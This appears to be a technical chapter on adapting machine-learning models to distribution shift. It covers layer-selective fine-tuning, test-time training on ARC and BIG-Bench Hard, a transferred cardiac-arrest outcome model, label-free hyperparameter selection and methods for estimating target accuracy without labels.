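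The table shows target accuracy on two natural shifts, with a CLIP model as the starting point. The tumour images come from a new hospital, and the satellite images differ in date and region.

| Layers tuned | Tumour images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |
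| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Hospitals light their slides differently, which may explain why changing the first layer was enough. In satellite images, regions differ in the shape and spacing of their buildings, which the later layers represent. Tuning only the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, was not the best choice on either dataset, so their method suits shifts in which the model's features already work for the target data.

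Tuning fewer layers helps mainly when target labels are scarce, because fewer parameters can fit chance variation in the examples. In tests on corrupted images with as few as one labelled image per class, tuning the first block did at least as well as tuning the whole network, but its advantage shrank as labels increased. The table also makes selective tuning look easier than it is, since practitioners don't know the best row in advance. Lee and colleagues tried choosing layers automatically by the size of their gradients, which beat tuning the whole network but did not beat choosing the best layers by hand. Some of the gaps are also uncertain, because results on satellite images varied by several points between runs.

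Which layers are updated can matter even more without labels. The same researchers adapted a network to a stream of corrupted ImageNet images by making its predictions more confident and more consistent across altered copies of each image. Updating every layer throughout the stream cut accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. When they restored the original network after every image, updating every layer gave 47.8% accuracy, so the damage came from accumulated updates.

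### Examples in the prompt and training on them

Language models can also use a few labelled examples through in-context learning. A user puts the examples in the prompt, and the model infers the task from them without any change to its parameters. This takes little compute, but it relies on abilities the model already has.

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, changes the model but limits how much. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

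W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or about 3% as many as W. The added matrices are called an adapter, and a developer can remove them to recover the original model.

Test-time training combines the two. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a temporary adapter on each task's solved examples just before the model answered that task's questions. Unlike majority-vote training, this uses true answers. The steps are:

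1. Remove one solved example and treat it as a question, with the remaining examples as its prompt.
2. Repeat with each example removed in turn and the others in different orders.
3. Train the adapter to predict the answers.
4. Put all the solved examples in the prompt, ask the real question, and discard the adapter when the task is finished.

With three solved examples, removing each one leaves two that can go in either order, which makes six practice questions.

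The method was tested on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ten solved examples per task.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 50.5% |
| Low-rank tuning on one example at a time | 51.5% |
| Test-time training | 57.8% |

Low-rank tuning on each example separately barely improved on prompting. Most of the gain came from training the model on practice questions preceded by other examples, the same format as the real question.

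The gain varied greatly between tasks. Test-time training beat the prompt by at least two points on 12 tasks and trailed it by at least that much on two others. It did best on tasks with a regular structure, such as matching brackets, where some gains were between 20 and 50 points. On evaluating logical expressions, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this task needs step-by-step calculation, which training on final answers doesn't teach, and that it had probably appeared in the model's pretraining data. They consider it an open question which tasks benefit.

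The method had a larger effect on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A Llama model trained on artificial puzzles solved 18.3% of the public validation set, and test-time training raised this to 47.1%. Part of the gain came from having the model also solve rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle and choosing the final answer by vote.

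Rotations and flips also increased the number of practice questions. In tests with a smaller model, training without these rotations and flips reduced the number of solved puzzles by 55%. Training on one example at a time reduced it by 38%, and sharing a single adapter among all puzzles reduced it by 24%. But sharing an adapter improved accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, where written instructions distinguish the tasks and practice on one can help with another. ARC puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so training on one can interfere with solving another.

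ARC also shows how hard it is to know what a pretrained model was trained on. Test-time training, combined with another team's model and a program-writing system, scored 61.9% on the public puzzles, slightly above the human average of 60.2%, but the combined system scored only 47.5% on a set that the organisers do not publish. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles may differ more from the training data. They also acknowledge that Llama may have been pretrained on the public puzzles and that they tuned their settings on 80 of them. Any of the three would produce such a gap, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which ones did.

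*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a competition to solve these puzzles, described test-time training as a dominant approach among language models. It predicted that the technique would become the main way for such systems to improve on tasks outside their pretraining. That prediction looks too narrow, because Akyürek and colleagues' own comparison includes a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering. The other language models in the comparison, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 9% and 21%. Research on how much test-time training to use has nevertheless continued, as in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026).

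These comparisons involve models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a much larger model would gain. They suggest trying examples in the prompt first, especially for a familiar task or a single question. Test-time training is more promising when the task follows an unfamiliar but regular rule, and its extra computation is easier to justify when one adapter can be reused for many questions. On most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, ten solved examples served for 240 questions, whereas an ARC puzzle has at most three questions.

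### A cardiac-arrest model moved from Japan to Vietnam

Hospitals face the same choices with much smaller models. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, researchers at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and their collaborators adapted a model that predicts how well the brain will recover after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The model had been developed on 46,918 patients in Japan, and they adapted it to a Vietnamese cohort of 243. According to the Duke-NUS press release *AI tools improve diagnostics and patient outcome prediction in resource-limited healthcare settings* (2026), the adapted model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about 80% of the time, compared with around 46% for the original.

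The study's preprint, *Leveraging AI and Transfer Learning to Enhance Outcome Prediction*, shows that these percentages are values of AUROC, the measure called AUC in the pneumonia study.

| Cohort | Original Japanese model (95% interval) | Adapted model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 243 patients | 0.467 (0.141–0.785) | 0.807 (0.626–0.948) |
| Singapore, 15,916 patients | 0.945 (0.929–0.958) | 0.955 (0.940–0.967) |

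Computer Weekly described the rise in AUROC in Vietnam as an improvement in diagnostic accuracy, which is a different measure. AUROC depends only on how well the model ranks patients. If 95% of patients had a poor outcome, a model that predicted a poor outcome for everyone would be 95% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

Adaptation must have changed how the model ranked the Vietnamese patients. Moving the alarm threshold, or correcting every patient's probability for a different recovery rate, would have kept the patients in the same order and so left the AUROC unchanged. Reversing the original ranking would not have been enough either, because it would have given an AUROC of only 0.533.

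The original model's interval in Vietnam runs from far worse than guessing to fairly good, so the data do not show that it was useless there. Intervals this wide suggest that one of the two outcomes was rare among the patients tested. If only four of them recovered well, for example, each would determine a quarter of the AUROC, and moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise it by 0.25. The number of patients with the rarer outcome therefore matters more than the total of 243. The cohort also had to provide data for adaptation, and patients used for that can no longer be used to test the model fairly.

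The two intervals overlap between 0.626 and 0.785, but the improvement could still be real, and the preprint calls it significant. If both models ranked the same patients, an interval for the difference between their scores would be more informative, because a patient who is hard to rank affects both scores. The adapted model's interval lies entirely above 0.5, which is better evidence that it learned something useful than the size of the increase from 0.467.

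Comparison with a model trained only on Vietnamese patients would show how much the Japanese data contributed. With so few patients, that model might well do badly. In the Swiss sepsis study by Tranchellini and colleagues, a network trained from scratch on about 1,200 local stays did worse than the American network used unchanged. But the Swiss network had many parameters to fit, and a simple model that uses a few well-chosen measurements can need much less data.

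In Singapore, the original model was already very good and adaptation added only 0.01, so the value of local labels depended heavily on where the model was used. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* found a pattern more like the one in the small cohort. Ready-made British models gave the worst predictions at Vietnamese hospitals, and models adapted with local data gave the best, though their AUROC was still only between 0.663 and 0.727.

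## Judging adaptation without target labels, and what benchmarks show

The hospitals in the last two studies could check a model against patient outcomes. A developer with only unlabelled target data has no such check, but needs one well before deployment because every adaptation method has settings to choose. Domain-adversarial training needs a weight for its alignment term, self-training needs a confidence cut-off for pseudo-labels, and both need a stopping point. The best settings are those that give the highest target accuracy, which the developer can't measure without labels.

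Source accuracy is a poor substitute. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on digits, DANN's target accuracy fell while its source accuracy kept rising.

### Tuning on the target's labels

Researchers need target labels to report results, so they can easily use the same labels for tuning. Suppose a model is right on 70% of target examples before adaptation, and adaptation gives 80% with one setting and 50% with another. A researcher who uses the labels to pick the better setting reports a gain of 10 points, but a user without labels who picks a setting at random can expect 65%, a loss of 5 points.

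Chance adds to the inflation. On 1,000 test images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 70% of the time typically varies by about 1.4 points. If 100 equally good settings had independent errors, the best score among them would be about 3.6 points too high. The real effect is smaller, because models tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Of the 35 papers with official code, 30 used all the target labels to choose their settings, and two more used a subset. Six of the papers claimed to use one of three label-free methods, but the code for five of those papers used target labels.

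They then retested methods from 20 papers on 19 source-target pairs. For each pair, every method started from the same source-trained network, and they tried 100 random choices of settings per method. They still tuned with target labels, but scored the results on target images held out of training. The table shows the best methods' lead, in percentage points, on the pair where it was largest. Office-31 and Office-Home contain pictures of everyday objects from different sources, such as shop websites and webcams.

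| Dataset | Lead over | Reported in 2021 papers | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Unadapted network | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Office-31 | DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| Office-Home | Unadapted network | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| Office-Home | DANN | 20.3 | 7.9 |

As in DomainBed, much of the apparent progress disappeared when methods were compared with a carefully run baseline. Some of the difference may come from the retest, which used smaller training sets and fixed some choices, such as the optimiser, in ways that may have favoured some methods.

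Averaged over all Office-Home pairs, the unadapted network scored 62.6%, DANN 65.7% and the best method, MCC, 69.8%. MCC trains the network to confuse classes less often on target images. Seven of the 29 versions tested scored below the unadapted network, even when tuned with target labels. The ranking depended on the task. With plain handwritten digits as the source and digits on coloured backgrounds as the target, DANN raised accuracy from 57.7% to 93.8%, while MCC reached only 63.1%.

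### Choosing settings without labels

Musgrave and colleagues also tested three scores that need no target labels:

- **Information maximisation** rewards a model whose individual predictions are confident but whose predictions overall are spread evenly over the classes.
- **Deep embedded validation (DEV)** averages the model's loss on source examples, with more weight on those that resemble target examples.
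- **Soft neighbourhood density (SND)** rewards features that put each target image close to many others.

Each score can rate a bad model highly. A model that swaps two equally common classes gets the same information maximisation score as one that labels them correctly. DEV uses importance weighting and so has the same problems. SND gives a high score to a model that maps every target image to the same point.

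That last failure occurred in practice. When SND chose both the method and its settings, it picked a model with 3.2% accuracy on every Office-31 pair, which is what a model gets by putting every image in the same one of the 31 classes. This happened even after the researchers had discarded every model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the unadapted network's.

With the same filter, models chosen by information maximisation averaged 68.7% over 11 pairs, and those chosen by DEV averaged 67.5%. Models chosen using target labels would have averaged over 82%. The unadapted network averaged 71.5% on those pairs, so a developer who relied on either score might have done better not to adapt. The comparison is inexact because the unadapted network was tested on a separate set of target images.

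The loss was smaller when the developer had already chosen a method and only needed to choose its settings. With MCC, the average loss from using DEV instead of target labels was 3.3 points, about half of MCC's gain over the unadapted network on the two Office datasets.

Musgrave and colleagues argue that any available target labels should be used for training, which turns the problem into few-shot adaptation. But a few labels may be more useful for checking models than for training them. Twenty random labels are enough to reveal that a model puts everything in one class, whereas 20 extra training examples may hardly change a large network. Finer distinctions between models need more labels. Under Lee and colleagues' formula for choosing between heads, being 95% sure of finding the best of 100 settings takes up to about 1,660 labels when the next best is 10 points worse.

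### A wider test of label-free selection

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison beyond images to text, tables and brain signals, using 51 source-target pairs from eight real datasets. They tested 20 "shallow" methods, which adapt fixed features instead of training a neural network. They also tested seven deep methods on four of the datasets.

They used nested cross-validation. For the shallow methods, they split the source and target data five times into 80% for development and 20% for the final test. They then split the development data again and chose the settings with a label-free score. They used target labels only for the final test and to measure how much better settings chosen with labels would have been.

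The table shows how closely each score tracked target accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

| Score | What it measures | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels | Accuracy on held-out target data | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | Whether source labels survive a round trip | 0.71 |
| Importance weighting | Source accuracy, weighted towards the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal | Consistency on blends of target inputs | 0.34 |
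| DEV, SND and prediction entropy | Weighted source loss, density and confidence | 0.06 or less |

Circular validation adapts a model from source to target and uses it to label the target data. It then treats those labels as true, adapts back to the source, and measures how many of the original source labels it recovers. Errors in the two directions can cancel out. In Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, aligning the features gives every target input the opposite of its true label. The same alignment on the way back would restore every source label, so the method would give a perfect score despite a target accuracy of 0%.

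The correlations also overstate how useful the scores are. They pool results from all the datasets, so they are stronger if a score is higher on easy datasets, which doesn't help anyone choose settings for a particular dataset. When the circular validation score was close to 1, accuracy could be anywhere between 50% and 100%. For some methods, choosing settings with the best label-free score gave accuracy up to 10% lower than choosing them with target labels.

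The most reliable methods made only simple changes. LinOT, which applies a linear transformation to make the source features resemble the target's, had the best average rank. Its mean accuracy over the eight datasets was about 71%, compared with 65% for source-only training and 87% for training on target labels, so it closed about a quarter of the gap. More flexible methods had larger gains and larger losses. For example, MapOT, an optimal transport method, raised accuracy on newsgroup posts from 59% to 76% but lowered it on mushroom classification from 72% to 63%.

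Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because Lalou and colleagues used target labels to choose the label-free score that worked best for each method on average across the real datasets. They also write that DANN and two other deep methods improved on every dataset, but their table shows DANN falling from 54% to 41% on brain signals.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

After choosing a model, a developer still needs to know whether it is good enough to use. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a model's target accuracy is as hard as adapting it. Without assumptions about the classifier, a developer can calculate its target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs only if those data and the assumptions about the shift fully determine Pₜ(y|x).

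The medical test from earlier shows why. It is positive for 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, half the source patients are ill, and 23% of target patients test positive. Consider a classifier that always answers "healthy". Under label shift, the target prevalence is 5%, so the classifier is wrong for 5% of patients. Under covariate shift, 80% of people who test positive and 20% of those who test negative are ill, as in the source. The target prevalence is then 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20% = 34%, so the classifier is wrong for 34% of patients. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no method can estimate the error correctly in both.

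Garg and colleagues nevertheless found a simple method that often works, which they call average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out source examples.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of those examples exceeds.
3. Predict that target accuracy equals the share of target inputs above this threshold.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of source examples, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of all source examples. If its confidence is above 0.7 on 75% of target examples, the estimated target accuracy is 75%. The estimate is correct if the number of examples below the threshold matches the number of mistakes in both domains, even if the model's mistakes are on other examples.

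The table shows the average error of three estimates, in percentage points. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. Another requires training a second model in the same way, and uses the share of target inputs on which the two models disagree as the estimated error rate. Non-living-26 is built like Living-17. In both, the target images can show either the same varieties of each class as the source images or new ones.

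| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, same varieties | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new varieties | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living-26, new varieties | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three methods on all six, but its errors were large when the target contained new varieties. For comparison, if a model's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 random target labels is off by about 3 points on average, whatever the shift. ATC was therefore more accurate than 100 labels would have been on natural shifts of ImageNet, but much less accurate on new varieties.

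### Where confidence misleads

A simple example shows when ATC works. Suppose a classifier's score for label 1 is r + m, where r comes from a reliable feature and m from a misleading one. For examples with label 1, r is spread evenly between 0 and 4, and m is 1 if the misleading feature matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier gets these examples right when the score is positive, and its confidence grows with the size of the score. For examples with label 0, the signs are reversed.

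When the misleading feature matches the label, the score is at least 1 and the model is always right. When it doesn't, the score runs from −1 to 3, so the model is wrong a quarter of the time. If 20% of source examples are mismatched, the source error is 5%. ATC sets its threshold at an absolute score of 0.5, because 5% of source examples lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

If 60% of target examples are mismatched, the error rises to 15%, and the share of scores between −0.5 and 0.5 also rises to 15%, so ATC's estimate is exactly right. Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate stays exact for any change in how often the misleading feature matches the label, if the reliable feature keeps the same distribution within each class.

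Now suppose that 20% of target examples are mismatched, as in the source, but r runs only from 0 to 1. The mismatched examples have scores from −1 to 0, so the model gets all of them wrong and its error is 20%. Only half of them have a score close enough to 0 to count as uncertain, so ATC estimates an error of 10%.

ATC can fail more badly when a model is confidently wrong. If a network has learned the colour rule and predicts label 1 for red squares with near-total confidence, ATC will estimate its accuracy at close to 100% when the true figure is 50%. ATC is also a risky way to compare models adapted by entropy minimisation, because a model that has collapsed into predicting a single class for every input would get an estimated accuracy of 100%.

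### Agreement between many models

Researchers had already noticed that when they plotted many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy, the points often lay close to a straight line. A developer could use this line to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to fit nearly the same line without those labels.

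They looked at agreement, the share of inputs on which two models make the same prediction. When the accuracies of many neural networks lay on a line, so did the agreements between pairs of them, with almost the same slope and intercept. The procedure is therefore to

1. measure the agreement of many pairs of networks on source inputs and on target inputs;
2. check that the points lie close to a line;
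3. use that line to convert each network's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network with 90% source accuracy should then have a target accuracy of 81.4%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

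On datasets where the pattern holds, Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points, though the estimate for a particular network can be further off. On CIFAR-10.2, another imitation of CIFAR-10, each set of points lies very close to a line, but the two lines have different slopes. At 90% source accuracy, the agreement line gives 80.2% and the accuracy line 75.7%.

Unlike ATC, this method can show when its estimates are unreliable. On tumour slides from a new hospital, source accuracy explained only 26% of the variation in target accuracy, and source agreement explained only 23% of the variation in target agreement. A developer would see that the agreement points were scattered and know not to trust the line.

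The warning isn't always reliable, because nobody has shown why the pattern should hold. Baek and colleagues found matching slopes for neural networks but not for other kinds of model, such as random forests. The method also depends on the networks making sufficiently different mistakes. If every network had learned the colour rule, they would all agree on every red square, and the estimate would be far too high. Lee and colleagues' two ordinary networks shared this kind of bias on the bird task.

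### Searching for a model that disagrees

A more cautious approach is to look for the worst case. Rosenfeld and Garg's *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) defines the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as

Δ(h, h′) = disₜ(h, h′) − disₛ(h, h′),

the share of target inputs on which they disagree minus the share of source inputs. If one rule y* gives the correct label in both domains, an error is simply a disagreement with y*, so

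eₜ(h) = eₛ(h) + Δ(h, y*).

The learner doesn't know y*, but it can train a critic h′ that agrees with h on the source as much as possible and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of y*, then

eₜ(h) ≤ eₛ(h) + Δ(h, h′),

apart from sampling error. Suppose a model has a source error of 5%, and its critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs. The target error is then at most 5% + 18% = 23%.

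This bound resembles Ben-David and colleagues' three-term bound, but it can be much lower because the search covers only critics of the model in use rather than all pairs of classifiers. The assumption about the critic replaces the unknown joint error λ. The assumption is plausible because the true rule, unlike the critic, was not chosen to disagree with the model.

When the shape and colour rules are the only candidates, each is the other's critic, and the bound is 50% for both, the same as the three-term bound.

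The bound fails if the critic can't represent what the model has failed to learn. For example, a critic whose features contain only colour cannot find the shape rule, so the bound may be close to 0. Training may also fail to find the critic that disagrees most with the model, because the substitute losses used for the search don't always lead to it.

Under concept shift, the argument fails at an earlier step. In Lee, Chen and colleagues' example, every digit label y became 9 − y but the images stayed the same. A critic that agrees with the model on source images will therefore agree with it on target images. The bound stays near the source error, while the true target error of a good source model is close to 100%.

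### Eight realistic datasets

The most popular adaptation benchmarks test transfer from photographs to sketches or from one digit dataset to another. Sagawa and colleagues built WILDS 2.0 to test whether the same methods help with shifts that occur in practice. It adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets, including the tumour slides described in the opening section.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* compared ERM with three families of methods: alignment (DANN and CORAL), self-training (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student), and pretraining on unlabelled data (SwAV, a contrastive method, for images and continued word prediction for text). The researchers tuned every method without target labels, using labelled data from other shifted domains, such as a fourth hospital. A developer with no labelled data outside the source would have had a harder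 time tuning them.

The table shows target scores for ERM and for the best method in each family. The measures differ between datasets, but higher is always better.

| Task | ERM | Alignment | Self-training | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in slides from a new hospital | 82.0 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use in later satellite images | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animals at new camera sites | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
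| Wealth from satellite images of new countries | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads in new fields | 50.5 | – | 49.3 | – |
| Activity of new kinds of molecule | 28.3 | 26.6 | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments, worst-served group | 66.6 | – | 66.9 | 65.7 |
| Product reviews by new customers | 54.2 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 53.9 |

Only tumour slides and land use showed clear gains. Self-training's small advantage on toxic comments is well within the variation between runs. Choosing the best method in each family also overstates how well the family performs. On tumour slides, for example, DANN scored 68.4%, Pseudo-Label 67.7% and FixMatch 71.0%, all more than 10 points below ERM.

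Data augmentation accounts for a large part of the success on tumour slides. ERM scored 70.8% without it and 82.0% with it. The augmentation included colour shifts that imitate the different stains hospitals use. Comparing SwAV with ERM without augmentation would have shown a gain of about 21 points, but 11 of those came from augmentation, which needs no unlabelled data.

The methods that succeeded also depend on augmentation. SwAV and Noisy Student train a network to respond similarly to altered versions of an image, which only makes sense if the alterations leave the label unchanged. Cropping a photograph of a wheat field can remove some of the wheat heads the model has to find, and there are no well-established ways to alter a molecule or a sentence. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used no augmentation on the last four tasks in the table.

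Noisy Student and FixMatch use similar techniques, but FixMatch creates new pseudo-labels for every batch from the start of training, while Noisy Student first trains a model fully on the source and then updates the pseudo-labels only occasionally. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that frequent updates may be harmful, which fits the fact that self-training can reinforce a model's early mistakes.

Despite these failures, the unlabelled inputs may still have been useful. On land use, true labels were also available for the "unlabelled" images, and ERM trained with them scored 58.7%. Noisy Student's 3-point gain was therefore about an eighth of the gain possible from the same images with labels. On the two text tasks, labels would have added only 2 or 3 points, so there was little for any method to gain.

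The results also depend on which unlabelled data were available. For the animal photographs, the extra images came from other cameras, not from the target sites. Continued pretraining had helped in Gururangan and colleagues' experiments, but their text included biomedical and computer science papers, which differ more from BERT's original training text than comments and reviews do.

The implementations were probably not at fault, because the same code beat ERM for every method except CORAL when adapting from photographs to sketches. More likely, success on the usual benchmarks is weak evidence about other shifts.

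These scores come from 2021 networks, many of which started from ImageNet or BERT weights. Larger pretraining changes the baseline that adaptation has to beat. In Lee, Chen and colleagues' experiments, a CLIP model scored 86.2% on tumour slides from a new hospital before any adaptation, compared with 82.0% for ERM here, though the two tests may not match exactly. A stronger baseline leaves adaptation less room for improvement, but it may also supply more accurate pseudo-labels.

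### Adaptation and generalisation on the same roads

Adaptation studies seldom use the same tests as studies of OOD generalisation. In semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on, adaptation studies usually adapt a model from computer-generated street images to real ones and score it only on the intended target. Generalisation studies use different networks and training data, and score the model on several unseen datasets.

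Piva, de Geus and Dubbelman, in *Empirical Generalization Study* (2023), compared domain adaptation methods with domain generalisation methods. All methods used the same network design and the same labelled images, 2,975 Cityscapes street scenes, mostly from German cities. The adaptation methods could also use 25,000 unlabelled street scenes, 7,000 from the United States and 18,000 from around the world. They tested every model on three datasets that none of the models had seen, including one from India.

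The adaptation methods did better on the unseen datasets, raising performance by up to 30% without additional labels. Piva and colleagues report results similar to those from training with labels for all the data. Unlabelled images can therefore help a model in places other than where they were taken.

The comparison shows the value of varied unlabelled data to a developer choosing between the two approaches. It doesn't show that the adaptation methods themselves are superior, because they had more than nine times as many images to learn from. Such data doesn't always help, as Sagawa and colleagues' results with extra wildlife cameras show. Street scenes may be a favourable case, because roads, cars and pedestrians look broadly alike in most countries.

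### Detecting objects

An object detector must find an unknown number of objects, draw a box around each and name it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) reviews adaptation for this task and reports that researchers build methods on different assumptions and test them on different benchmarks. As a result, it is rarely clear why a method works in one setting and fails in another.

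Error bounds for classification, such as Ben-David and colleagues', do not carry over to object detection. They assume a fixed distribution of inputs, but many detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region, so the classifier's inputs depend on the detector itself. If fog reduces the share of pedestrians covered by a proposed region from 95% to 60%, even a perfect classifier will miss 40% of them. Aligning the features can change the proposals again.

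Mean average precision, the usual score, makes such problems hard to see because it combines finding, naming and locating objects in one number. Better naming can therefore hide less accurate boxes. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend measuring each stage separately, for example by checking how many real objects the proposals cover and how accurately the detector names objects when given the correct boxes.

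Both of those measurements require labelled target images. Estimating them from confidence would be especially difficult because an object that the detector never proposes has no confidence score, so a threshold like ATC's can count doubtful detections but not missed pedestrians.
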